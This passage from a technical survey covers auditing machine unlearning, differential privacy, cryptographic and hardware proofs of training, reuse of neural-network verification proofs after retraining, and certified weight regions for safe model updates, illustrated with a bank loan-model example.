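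Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited several methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. These are some of their results when they chose the removed records at random:

| Method | Formal guarantee | Lower bound on $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (limits the weights and adds noise) | yes | about 0 |
| Gradient ascent on the removed records | none | 79.5 |
| Further training on the retained records | none | 81.5 |
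| Hessian-based update | only for convex losses | 142.5 |

At $\varepsilon = 80$, the definition allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{34}$, so it guarantees nothing useful. The Hessian-based method does have a proof, but it assumes a convex loss, which has no separate local minima for training to settle in. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the certificate didn't apply.

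A low bound is much weaker evidence than a high one. For model clipping, the audit gave a bound near zero even when the claimed $\varepsilon$ was 100,000. Either the method unlearns far better than claimed or the audit isn't sensitive enough. Results also vary with the data. Gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17 on a model of Shakespeare's text. The audit also takes a lot of computation. Model clipping had six candidate batches and therefore 20 ways to choose half of them. With 50 calibration runs for each choice and 100 further runs, one setting takes about 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning.

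The result of unlearning can also depend on the order of training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies local methods, which use only gradients on the records to remove. It applies the same gradient ascent to two copies of a linear model that has more parameters than it needs, where the copies learned the same datasets in opposite orders. The copies' predictions move apart exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one can stay close to a given retrained model. Even if each copy is compared with a model retrained in its own order, at least one copy must miss its target after enough steps, because the gap between the two targets is fixed.

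They found the same dependence on training order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The loss of accuracy on a set of maths problems after unlearning differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders, and forgetting was slowest when the material to be removed was the last thing the model had learned. The result doesn't cover methods that use the retained data or that prepare for unlearning during training.

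### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record before anyone asks for a deletion. A training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S].$$

Someone who sees the model therefore learns very little about whether Dana's record was in the data. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including the record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. The inequality also means that leaving the model unchanged counts as $\varepsilon$-certified unlearning of any single record. For a group of $m$ records, applying the inequality once per record shows that leaving the model unchanged is $m\varepsilon$-certified unlearning.

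You can't establish that a training procedure is differentially private by examining a single model it produced. Suppose one procedure ignores the data and always returns version 1 of the loan model, which makes it perfectly private. Another returns version 1 if the data includes Dana's record and version 2 if it doesn't, so it isn't differentially private for any $\varepsilon$. Both procedures return version 1 on data that includes Dana's record.

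Even many outputs may not show whether a procedure is private. Suppose a procedure publishes all its training records with probability $10^{-12}$ and otherwise ignores them. It violates the inequality for every $\varepsilon$, because some results are possible with Dana's record and impossible without it, but a billion runs would almost certainly not publish the records even once. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved that no finite number of queries can verify the property if the tester has no other information about the algorithm. A common relaxation adds a small $\delta$ to the right-hand side, which permits rare failures like this one. A tester can verify the relaxed property, but the number of queries needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. Gilbert and McMillan also showed that verifying privacy is at least as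 hard as breaking it. If a tester needs only $r$ samples per dataset, then any algorithm that is far from private has two neighbouring datasets that someone could tell apart with $r$ samples.

People therefore establish differential privacy by analysing the training algorithm. The standard algorithm for neural networks, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can contribute to a training step and then adds random noise. People use a mathematical proof to calculate $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from the limit and the amount of noise.

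### Privacy over many updates

Later processing preserves differential privacy as long as it doesn't use the private data again. Let $f$ be any such processing and $T$ any set of final results. Then $f(\mathcal{A}(D))$ is in $T$ exactly when $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is in the set $S$ of models that $f$ sends to $T$, and the inequality already covers every set $S$. (If $f$ is random, the same argument works for each value of its random choices.)

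The bank can therefore compress a privately trained model, round its coefficients or fine-tune it on public data without changing $\varepsilon$. It could even raise the income coefficient of version 1 to 2.1 by hand. That would break rule A, as version 3 did, but it couldn't reveal anything more about Dana.

Retraining on the private data does have a cost. Suppose the bank trains $k$ times with fresh randomness, and each run is $\varepsilon$-differentially private. The probability of a particular sequence of models is the product of $k$ probabilities, each of which changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ when Dana's record is removed. The whole sequence can therefore change by a factor of up to

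$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon} \times \cdots \times e^{\varepsilon}}_{k} = e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

With monthly retraining at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, three years of models have a total $\varepsilon$ of up to 3.6, and the factor rises from 1.11 to about 37. More careful accounting can give a smaller total if the bank accepts a small $\delta$. The bank can also limit the total by training only on the last 12 months of loans. Each record then takes part in at most 12 runs, for a total of at most 1.2.

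Exact unlearning has no comparable guarantee for a sequence of models. The new model contains no trace of Dana's record, but someone who kept the old model can compare the two. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite earlier work that used differences between such models to infer or even reconstruct deleted records.

### Proving how a hidden model was trained

A bank usually won't publish its loan records or its model, so it needs a way to show that it followed a procedure without revealing either. It can do this with two cryptographic tools. A commitment keeps a file secret and prevents its owner from swapping in a different one later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about the committed files is true and reveals nothing else about them.

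*Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines a proof of training with these tools. The training algorithm $\mathcal{T}$ is public. The bank commits to its data $D$, the random numbers $J$ and the model $M$, and proves that $M = \mathcal{T}(D, J)$. If $\mathcal{T}$ is DP-SGD, the proof can support a privacy guarantee. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes Confidential-DPproof, a system that does this.

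For unlearning, the bank would prove that it trained the new model on data without Dana's record. The random numbers need care, because a bank that chooses its own batches could look for ones that mimic her record. *zkUnlearner* (2025) includes defences against two published forging methods.

Such proofs are slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes of proving time per training step for VGG-11, a small image network by current standards. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days. The paper's own method for language models instead proves that a committed model achieves a certain score on test data that the auditor chooses afterwards. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, however long the training had been. But this proof covers only the finished model's performance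 on the chosen data, so it can't establish exact unlearning or differential privacy.

Hardware attestation is much faster. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and sign a statement of what ran there. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this to attest the training, fine-tuning and evaluation of large models. The hardware computes fingerprints of the data, the operation and the resulting model, and signs them together. Training reads records in random order from a disk that the owner controls, so the data's fingerprint doesn't depend on the order. The overhead was below 11% for common operations. The verifier has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which made the chips, and the guarantee doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware.

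Both methods can show that a bank ran a certain procedure on certain data, but the data can still make the result misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine recent schemes for certifying models cryptographically and found six at least partly vulnerable. In one experiment, a model passed an audit with more than 99% accuracy but was right on less than 30% of new cases from the same distribution. The cryptography worked as intended, but the scheme assumed that good results on the audit data would carry over to new data. This assumption fails if the provider knows the audit data before committing to a model.

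Their remedy is to audit with data independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the provider commits first, the auditor then draws fresh data, and nobody reuses those data in a later audit. Liang and colleagues' protocol also has the provider commit before the auditor chooses the data.

Luck and colleagues found a second failure, which affects certificates of differential privacy and which fresh test data don't fix. The inequality protects one record, and the bank's promise to Dana depends on her having only one. If her data occur in ten records, the guarantee for her as a person weakens from $\varepsilon$ to as much as $10\varepsilon$, and a valid proof of correct training won't reveal this. The bank could also prove that no customer number occurs twice in the committed data, but someone would still have to check that each person has only one customer number.

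## Can a proof about one neural network be reused after retraining?

A retrained network generally isn't a refinement of the old one, so proofs about the old network don't automatically apply to it. But a proof can take hours of computation, and a verifier may be able to reuse some of that work to prove the same property of the new network faster. Other methods prove that the new network stays close to the old one. This is a different claim, and it implies that the new network has the original property only under certain conditions.

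### How a verifier works

Suppose the bank adds an interest surcharge for applicants with unstable incomes. The input $x$ is the change in an applicant's income over the past year, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A network with two ReLU neurons computes the surcharge $y$ in percentage points:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = a + b.$$

The bank wants a proof that the surcharge never exceeds 1.5. A verifier first computes a range for each neuron, one layer at a time, using a method called bound propagation. It finds that $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1, so the surcharge $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows $a$ and $b$ to both be 1, when one of them is always 0.

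The verifier therefore splits the problem according to whether neuron $a$ is on:

- If $x \ge 0$, then $b = 0$ and $a \le 1$, so $y \le 1$.
- If $x < 0$, then $a = 0$ and $b \le 1$, so $y \le 1$.

The limit holds in both cases, which completes the proof. The proof is a tree with an inconclusive bound at the root and a successful bound at each of its two leaves. This method is called branch and bound. In a larger network, the verifier splits a case on another neuron whenever its bound is still too loose. It also runs the actual network on inputs that might violate the limit, and stops if one does.

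Better bounds can reduce the number of splits. If a neuron's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, many verifiers use the straight line

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l).$$

For the surcharge network, this gives $a \le (x+1)/2$ and $b \le (1-x)/2$, so $y \le 1$ without any splits. In deep networks, the errors from these lines build up from layer to layer, and hard properties usually still need many splits.

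### Starting from the old case tree

Suppose the bank retrains the network and gets $y = 1.1a + 1.2b$. A verifier that starts from scratch computes a bound of 2.3 at the root, which is inconclusive, and then bounds of 1.1 and 1.2 in the two cases. Incremental verification starts from the old leaves, so it computes two bounds instead of three.

Reusing the old tree can't produce a false proof, whatever the new weights are. Neuron $a$ is still either on or off for every input, so the old leaves cover all the cases, and the verifier checks each leaf against the new weights. An unsuitable tree can make verification slower.

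The saving is smaller if retraining moves the points at which the neurons switch on. Suppose the new network is

$$a = \text{ReLU}(x + 0.3), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(-x + 0.3), \qquad y = a + b.$$

With $a$ off, the bound is 1.3. With $a$ on, $a$ can reach 1.3 and $b$ can reach 0.6, so the bound is 1.9 and the verifier has to split again on $b$. The two new cases have bounds of 1.2 and 1.3, which completes the proof. Starting from the old leaves took four computations, one fewer than starting from scratch would have taken.

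Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues introduced this approach in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), with a tool called IVAN that also removes splits that did little to tighten the old bounds. In their example with four ReLU neurons, verification takes nine bound computations from scratch, five from the old leaves, and three from the trimmed tree. They also proved that the old and new trees are identical if the weights change by less than a certain amount. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting over for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

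*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a newer tool that changes the order in which the verifier visits the leaves. Olive gives priority to the leaves that seem most likely to contain a violation, based on their depth in the tree and how far their bounds were from proving the property. One variant also spends some time on leaves that seem less likely to contain one, in case the old tree is misleading.

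They tested robustness on 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks. They had altered the networks by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, or by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. These are some of the average speeds relative to plain branch and bound from scratch (MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small photographs):

| Network | Neurons | Change | IVAN | Olive (balanced variant) |
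|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 8-bit weights | 3.59× | 2.51× |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 12% pruned | 2.31× | 35.98× |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 8-bit weights | 1.78× | 2.14× |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 12% pruned | 2.92× | 14.99× |
| CIFAR-10, base | 4,582 | 3% pruned | 1.69× | 2.71× |
| CIFAR-10, base | 4,582 | 7% pruned | 0.07× | 0.07× |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3% pruned | 1.84× | 2.85× |
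| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 12% pruned | 0.03× | 0.03× |

The largest speed-ups overstate how much time can be saved when renewing a certificate. Olive's advantage over IVAN came mainly from problems where the altered network violated the property, because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample. When the property still held, both tools had to check every leaf and took about the same time. Finding out quickly that a guarantee no longer holds is useful, but saving about half the time seems more realistic for renewing one.

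The slowdowns are also large. At a speed of 0.07×, reuse took about 14 times as long as starting over. The percentage of pruned weights doesn't predict these slowdowns, since reuse worked on MNIST networks with 12% of their weights pruned but not on CIFAR-10 networks with 7% pruned. Zhang and colleagues leave a systematic way to measure network similarity for future work. A cautious user could run both methods side by side and stop when either finishes, but doubling the computation would cancel most of a twofold saving.

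Verification from scratch is improving too. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) orders the cases in a similar way without using an old proof, and reports speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10. These are maximums, whereas the table above shows averages, but a better solver may well save more time than reusing an old proof's tree.

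### Reusing the reasons why cases failed

A verifier can keep the combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out, instead of the whole tree. For the original surcharge network, "neuron $a$ is on" is one of these, because no input with $a$ on leads to a surcharge above 1.5. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reduces each combination to a minimal core, from which nothing more can be removed. A core from the old network may not hold for the new one. For example, if retraining gives $y = 1.6a + b$, the input $x = 1$ has $a$ on and a surcharge of 1.6, so "neuron $a$ is on" can no longer be ruled out. The tool therefore checks each core again before using it to skip cases.

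Quantisation left most cores intact. On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each, at least 90% of the cores in every old proof were still valid, and in 17.4% of the proofs all of them were. Pruning invalidated more cores. Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from eight small MNIST networks, and in 16.7% of cases fewer than a fifth of the cores were still valid. The average speed-ups were 14.1 times for quantisation and 9.2 times for pruning, but three of the pruned problems took much longer to solve. These speed-ups are relative to Li and Li's own basic solver, whose overall performance they acknowledge may be unsatisfactory, so the figures don't show that the method is faster than IVAN.

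In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) skip the second check. Skipping it is sound because they reuse cores only on the same network. The new question must also be narrower, with a smaller range of inputs or a smaller set of forbidden outputs. The bank could use this method if it raised the surcharge limit from 1.5 to 2, but not after retraining. Elsaleh and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 1.9 times on tasks that involve many related questions about one network.

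### Carrying over the ranges inside a proof

A verifier can also stop partway through a network if the values it has reached all lie in a set that an earlier proof covers. Such a set is called a template. For the original surcharge network, one template is the box in which $a$ and $b$ are both at most 0.6, since the surcharge is then at most 1.2. Any range of inputs whose values of $a$ and $b$ all fall inside the box needs no further checking.

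Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, found that a proof about one kind of change to an image often covers quite different changes too. They used a robustly trained MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. They compared a proof that let every pixel change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with cases where a patch of 2 by 2 pixels could change arbitrarily. The first set of images doesn't contain the second, but the values for 61% of the patches were inside the first proof's ranges by the first layer, and 83% were by the fifth. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the verifier's ranges become looser in later layers, and partly because networks gradually discard differences between similar images.

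A template makes a claim about the layers after it, so retraining those layers means checking the template again. With the new output $1.1a + 1.2b$, the surcharge within the box is at most 1.38, so the box remains usable. With $1.6a + b$, the bound is 1.56 and the box has to shrink. This check can save work because a single template may then be used to answer hundreds of questions about the new network. Proof transfer, a method from 2022, adapts templates in this way for approximate copies of a network, such as quantised ones.

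How often templates help is the subject of Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. They reused templates only across questions about one network, but reuse after an update depends on the same kind of match. Suppose a network has $L$ layers of equal cost, the template is at layer $k$, and a fraction $\rho$ of the questions fit inside it. If $h$ is the overhead of making and checking templates, as a fraction of the cost of a full proof, their model gives

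$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1 + h - \rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}}.$$

For a seven-layer network with a template at layer 3 and 5% overhead, the speed-up is about 1.7 if 80% of questions fit the template. If only 5% fit, the method is about 2% slower than not using templates. Even with no overhead and every question fitting, the speed-up can't exceed $L/k$, which is 2.3 here, because every question still has to pass through the first three layers.

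Das and colleagues explain poor matches by looking at which neurons are stable. A neuron is stable for a question if it is always on or always off for all of that question's inputs, which lets the verifier treat it exactly. A template has to be at least as loose as every question it covers, so a neuron that is unstable for any of those questions is also unstable in the template. If different neurons are unstable for different questions, a template that covers them all becomes too loose to prove anything. In their experiments, templates usually matched more questions when more neurons were stable across the questions. Exceptions included the early layers of some CIFAR-10 networks, where many neurons were stable but few questions matched.

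They then generated 750,000 questions per network about changes to a few pixels. A fixed choice of template layers from earlier work sped up verification by up to 1.91 times on some networks and slowed it by up to 14% on others. Their tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample questions per image before choosing the layers or turning templates off. It was faster than the fixed choice in 46 of 48 configurations, with an average speed-up of 1.13 times across all 48. On one MNIST network, templates matched 0.5% of the questions with the fixed choice and 88.7% with FastCert, but FastCert was still only 1.17 times as fast as using no templates.

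Match rates depended heavily on how the network was trained. Networks trained to be provably robust generally had higher rates than ordinary ones, and neither tool found any matches for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A developer who expects to recertify a model repeatedly might therefore save work by training it for provable robustness from the start, though the study didn't test this on updated networks.

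### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification asks how far apart the outputs of two networks can be on the same input. Bounding each network separately gives poor results. For the original surcharge network and the version with output $1.1a + 1.2b$, bound propagation gives ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.3, which would allow a difference of 2.3. A differential verifier follows the difference itself through the layers. The neurons $a$ and $b$ are the same in both networks, so the difference is $0.1a + 0.2b$, which is at most 0.3. (The true maximum is 0.2.)

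ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, two tools from 2020, introduced this kind of reasoning for compressed networks. In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues developed VeryDiff, a more efficient successor for networks that developers prune, and possibly retrain, before deployment. They also found that differential reasoning helps more with some definitions of equivalence than with others. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a copy that uses polynomial activation functions, which computation on encrypted data requires. All these tools work best when the two networks have the same architecture and similar weights.

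### When closeness preserves the old specification

A bound on the difference doesn't by itself show that the new network satisfies the old specification. If the old surcharge is at most $B$ and the new one is always within $\delta$ of it, the new surcharge is at most $B + \delta$. The limit of 1.5 therefore carries over if

$$B + \delta \le 1.5.$$

The original proof gave $B = 1$, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The version with output $1.1a + 1.2b$ differs from the original by at most 0.3, so it needs no further proof. But if the bank had kept only the conclusion "at most 1.5", the same comparison would show only that the new surcharge is at most 1.8. The bound that a verifier finds is therefore worth storing along with its yes-or-no answer.

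The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The network with shifted neurons has a surcharge of at most 1.3, but at $x = 0$ it differs from the original by 0.6, which is more than the margin. It still meets the specification there because the original surcharge was zero. Comparing the difference with the margin on each of several smaller ranges of $x$ would show that the network meets the specification throughout. A network can also satisfy the specification without being close to the old one, for example if its surcharge is always zero and the old network's surcharge reached 1.

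Classifiers need twice the margin, because two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network scores "stop sign" at least $m$ higher than every other class throughout some region, and each score changes by at most $\tau$ after an update. The lead can shrink by up to $2\tau$, so the network will still answer "stop sign" if $m > 2\tau$. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same condition to draw conclusions about an original network by verifying a pruned version. If $\tau$ is 0.2 and the pruned network's lead is 0.5, the original must give the same answer. If the lead is only 0.3, the test is inconclusive.

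Some properties hold with no margin, so a small change to the model can break them. Version 1 of the loan model gives scores just under 4 to debt-free applicants with incomes just under 2. Version 3's scores differ from version 1's by less than 0.2 for every income below 2, but that difference was enough to break rule A.

Rule B has the same weakness in a more basic form, because it requires two decisions to be equal. Version 1 ignores the postcode, but in a model whose scores are within $\delta$ of version 1's, changing the postcode can still change an applicant's score by up to $2\delta$. However small $\delta$ is, some possible applicants are close enough to the threshold for this to change the decision. Closeness therefore guarantees only the $2\delta$ limit on the postcode's effect on the score, which is weaker than Rule B.

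Teuber and colleagues propose a definition of equivalence that accounts for such cases. It requires the new network to agree with the old one wherever the old one was sufficiently confident. The guarantee can then cover large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen images, but it excludes inputs on which the old network was less confident.

### Reusing samples

Randomised smoothing doesn't analyse neurons at all. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose that with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the network gives a particular answer with probability at least $p > \tfrac12$. The smoothed answer then provably stays the same for every input within a distance of

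$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At $p = 0.9$ the distance is about $1.28\sigma$. The guarantee is statistical, because one has to estimate $p$ from samples.

After an update, a 2024 incremental method cited by Das and colleagues estimates how often the old and new networks disagree on the same noisy inputs, rather than estimating $p$ again from scratch. If they disagree with probability at most $\zeta$, the new network gives the old answer with probability at least $p - \zeta$. The tester can store the random seeds and the old answers, so only the new network has to run.

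This can save many samples, because a rate near zero is easier to pin down than one near 0.9. If the networks agree on all of 3,000 noisy copies, the disagreement rate is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The new probability is then at least 0.899, and the certified distance barely changes. Estimating a probability near 0.9 to within 0.001 from scratch would take roughly 240,000 samples. (The chance that the old estimate was wrong adds to the chance that the new one is.)

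Whether the certificate can be reused also depends on the old network's margin. If the old and new networks disagree on up to 3% of noisy copies, an old probability of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.87 for the new network, and the certified distance falls to about $1.13\sigma$. An old probability of 0.52 guarantees only 0.49, which is too low for a certificate.

### How large a network and how large a change?

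The altered networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Zhang and colleagues' largest has 6,756 neurons, and Li and Li's have at most 300. Das and colleagues used networks of up to 8,448 neurons but didn't change any weights. Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks because it only has to run them, but it certifies the smoothed classifier, which the bank would have to deploy instead of the original network.

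The changes were also small. Zhang and colleagues tested only quantisation and pruning, as did Li and Li. Both methods start from the old weights and try to preserve the old behaviour. Fine-tuning also starts from the old weights and might change them only slightly, but neither study measured speed-ups for it.

Reusing a proof is harder still when the network is retrained from a new random starting point, because the neurons may no longer correspond. Suppose the bank retrains the surcharge network and the two neurons swap roles, so that $a = \text{ReLU}(-x)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(x)$. The function is the same, but a tool that compares the networks neuron by neuron finds a difference of up to 1 in each, and can only bound the difference between the outputs by 2. The swap is easy to see and undo with two neurons, but a network with thousands of neurons that have all changed somewhat may have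 no good matching, and the bank would probably do better to verify the new network from scratch.

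## Can a guarantee be made to cover future updates in advance?

Methods that reuse an old proof still have to check each new version of a network. A developer can instead prove a property for a set of weights before making any updates, then keep the updated weights inside that set. The proof covers every such version, whatever data or training method produces it.

Version 2 of the loan model scores an application as $1.8i - 3d + 0.3p$. Suppose the bank keeps the debt weight at −3 but plans to retrain the income weight $a$ and the postcode weight $w$, both of which stay positive. Under rule A, nobody with an income below 2 may get a loan. Among those applicants, the highest scores go to people at postcode 1 with no debt, and their scores are always below $2a + w$. The bank approves scores of 4 or more, so a model obeys rule A if

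$$2a + w \le 4.$$

Every model in the box with $a$ between 1.7 and 1.84 and $w$ between 0.2 and 0.32 meets this condition, because the worst corner gives $3.68 + 0.32 = 4$. The box is a certified weight region, a set of model parameters that all provably satisfy the specification.

Suppose retraining now produces $a = 1.9$ and $w = 0.3$. This update breaks rule A, because an applicant at postcode 1 with income 1.95 and no debt scores 4.005 and gets a loan. The bank can project the update onto the box by moving each weight to the nearest permitted value, which gives $a = 1.84$ and $w = 0.3$. The projected model needs no new proof, but it probably fits the new loan records less well than the unprojected one.

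The box also excludes some models that obey the rule. With $a = 1.9$ and $w = 0.1$, for example, $2a + w$ is only 3.9, but projection would still change both weights.

### Safe update mechanisms

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply this idea to neural networks. They define an update mechanism $\mathcal{M}$ as anything that takes the current weights $\theta$ and a new dataset $\mathcal{D}'$ and proposes a change to the weights. A function $\phi$ measures how badly the model does on an example. In their experiments, its average is the error rate. The mechanism is $\delta$-safe if, for every dataset $\mathcal{D}'$,

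$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta + \mathcal{M}(\theta, \mathcal{D}'), x, y)\big] \le \delta,$$

where the average is over the original task's data. The error on the original task therefore stays within the limit even if an attacker chooses the new data. The definition requires nothing of the model's performance on the new task, so a mechanism that never changes the model is safe as long as the original model was.

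A certified weight region, called a locally invariant domain, is a connected set of weights that contains $\theta$ and in which every model meets the limit. Any update mechanism can be made safe by projecting its results onto such a region.

This guarantee covers average accuracy, whereas rule A covers every applicant. Two models in a region certified for 97% accuracy can make mistakes on different people, so an update may refuse a customer whom the old model correctly approved.

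### Searching for a large region

A larger region is more useful because it leaves more room to learn. Finding the largest region is intractable when it can have any shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes. They work out the method for boxes but also mention zonotopes, whose sides can slope and so could follow a boundary like $2a + w = 4$ more closely than a box could.

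Checking a box involves bound propagation with a range for every weight, which takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. The resulting bound on the error is never too low, so a certified box is always safe. The bound can be too high, however, which may make the certified box smaller than necessary.

The search looks for a box $T(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ lists the limits on each weight, by means of the function

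$$L(\alpha, \lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\left(\delta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \phi_{\text{IBP}}(T(\alpha), x_k, y_k)\right).$$

The first term is the size of the box. The sum is the average worst-case error over $n$ examples, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is a penalty for exceeding the limit $\delta$. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the box to increase $L$ and updating $\lambda$, which it raises if the error is above $\delta$ and lowers if the error is below it. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gives the algorithm no gradient to follow, so the search uses a smooth substitute. The final certificate uses the true accuracy.

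A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. If the two loan weights rise from version 2 by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta w$, rule A requires $2\Delta a + \Delta w \le 0.1$. The box's area, $\Delta a \cdot \Delta w$, is largest when $\Delta a = 0.025$ and $\Delta w = 0.05$. The box above allows increases of up to 0.04 and 0.02. Its area is smaller, but it is more useful if the new records require a higher income weight.

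Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found a similar effect in a network. Their boxes were still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early in the search. Later steps seemed mainly to widen the ranges of unimportant weights, while leaving almost no room to change the weights the next task needed. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when an update arrives.

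Knowing something about the next task helps a lot. In one test on handwritten digits, a network updated within an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task raised this to about 39%. Using a sample of the second task's data to decide which weights to leave free instead raised it to about 73%. Results varied widely between runs. The sample affects only how useful the region is, so the guarantee still holds if the next task turns out to be different.

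### Several requirements and limited data

Suppose the bank adds a rule that anyone with an income of at least 2.3 and no debt must get a loan. This requires $2.3a \ge 4$, so $a$ must be at least about 1.74. Both rules hold in the intersection of the two sets, where $a$ lies between 1.74 and 1.84 and $w$ has the same range as before.

When a network learns a series of tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues likewise compute a box for each task and intersect the boxes. Each intersection leaves either the same room for further updates or less. A developer who has kept some of the old data can instead compute a new box around the current weights that protects all the earlier tasks.

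The definition of safety refers to the average over all possible data, but the developer has only a sample. To guarantee an error rate of at most $\delta$ with confidence $1 - \beta$, the worst-case error on $N$ examples must be at most

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is about 0.039, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires a worst-case accuracy of about 93.9% on the sample. The developer must also choose the box without using the sample. Testing ten saved boxes on the same examples and keeping any that pass raises the correction to about 0.051. Drift can also invalidate the guarantee, because it covers only data like the original sample.

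### How much can a network learn inside a region?

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier method for confining weights to boxes, called InterContiNet. After each task, the method shrinks the box until even the worst model inside keeps a chosen fraction of the current accuracy. Each new box must lie inside the previous one. In one run, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. Keeping 95% of that accuracy would guarantee at least about 90.5% on that task, whatever the network learned later.

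InterContiNet then learned to recognise digits two at a time and had to tell all ten apart at the end. Its final accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 19.0% for ordinary training in the same order and 98.5% for training on all the digits at once. The method computes its guarantees on the training data and excludes batch normalisation, a common component of image networks. The box can also shrink until the network can learn nothing more.

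Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute such collapses to the way InterContiNet starts with a large box, which may be unsafe, and shrinks it. They also point out that InterContiNet searches for any valid region rather than the largest, which leaves less room to learn new tasks. Their own method was also faster than InterContiNet, taking 43 seconds on two digit tasks, including 13 to find the region, compared with 70. Ordinary training took 16 seconds.

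The newer method was competitive in accuracy with methods that offer no guarantee, but it certified only small networks in full. For photographs, the researchers trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then updated only the classifier at its end. For hate speech, they trained a single linear layer on numerical representations of text from five language models. Updating that layer on other datasets often preserved a useful guaranteed accuracy on the first dataset, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new one. These certificates don't cover changes to the language models themselves. Because the bounds become looser with depth, the method tends to give the early layers of a deep network such narrow ranges that they are effectively frozen.

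### Keeping a policy safe on its old task

For some systems, a certified region can guarantee safe behaviour in every relevant situation, not just on average. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for policies, which choose an action in each state. The method needs a finite set of states and a list of the unsafe actions in each. In Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes in the ice, and moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe.

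The policy assigns a probability to each action and takes the most likely one. Suppose a state has $k$ safe actions. If their total probability exceeds $k/(k+1)$, at least one has a probability above $1/(k+1)$. The unsafe actions together have less than $1/(k+1)$, so the most likely action is safe. This condition is smooth enough that the same kind of search can find a box of weights in which the condition holds in every state with an unsafe action.

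Anisimov and colleagues then retrained the agent on a map with its holes in different places, and tested it on the old map again. They compared their method with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them. The results are averages over ten runs on a 4-by-4 grid:

| Method | States with a safe choice (old map) | Safe journeys (old map) | Success rate (new map) |
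|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted retraining | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

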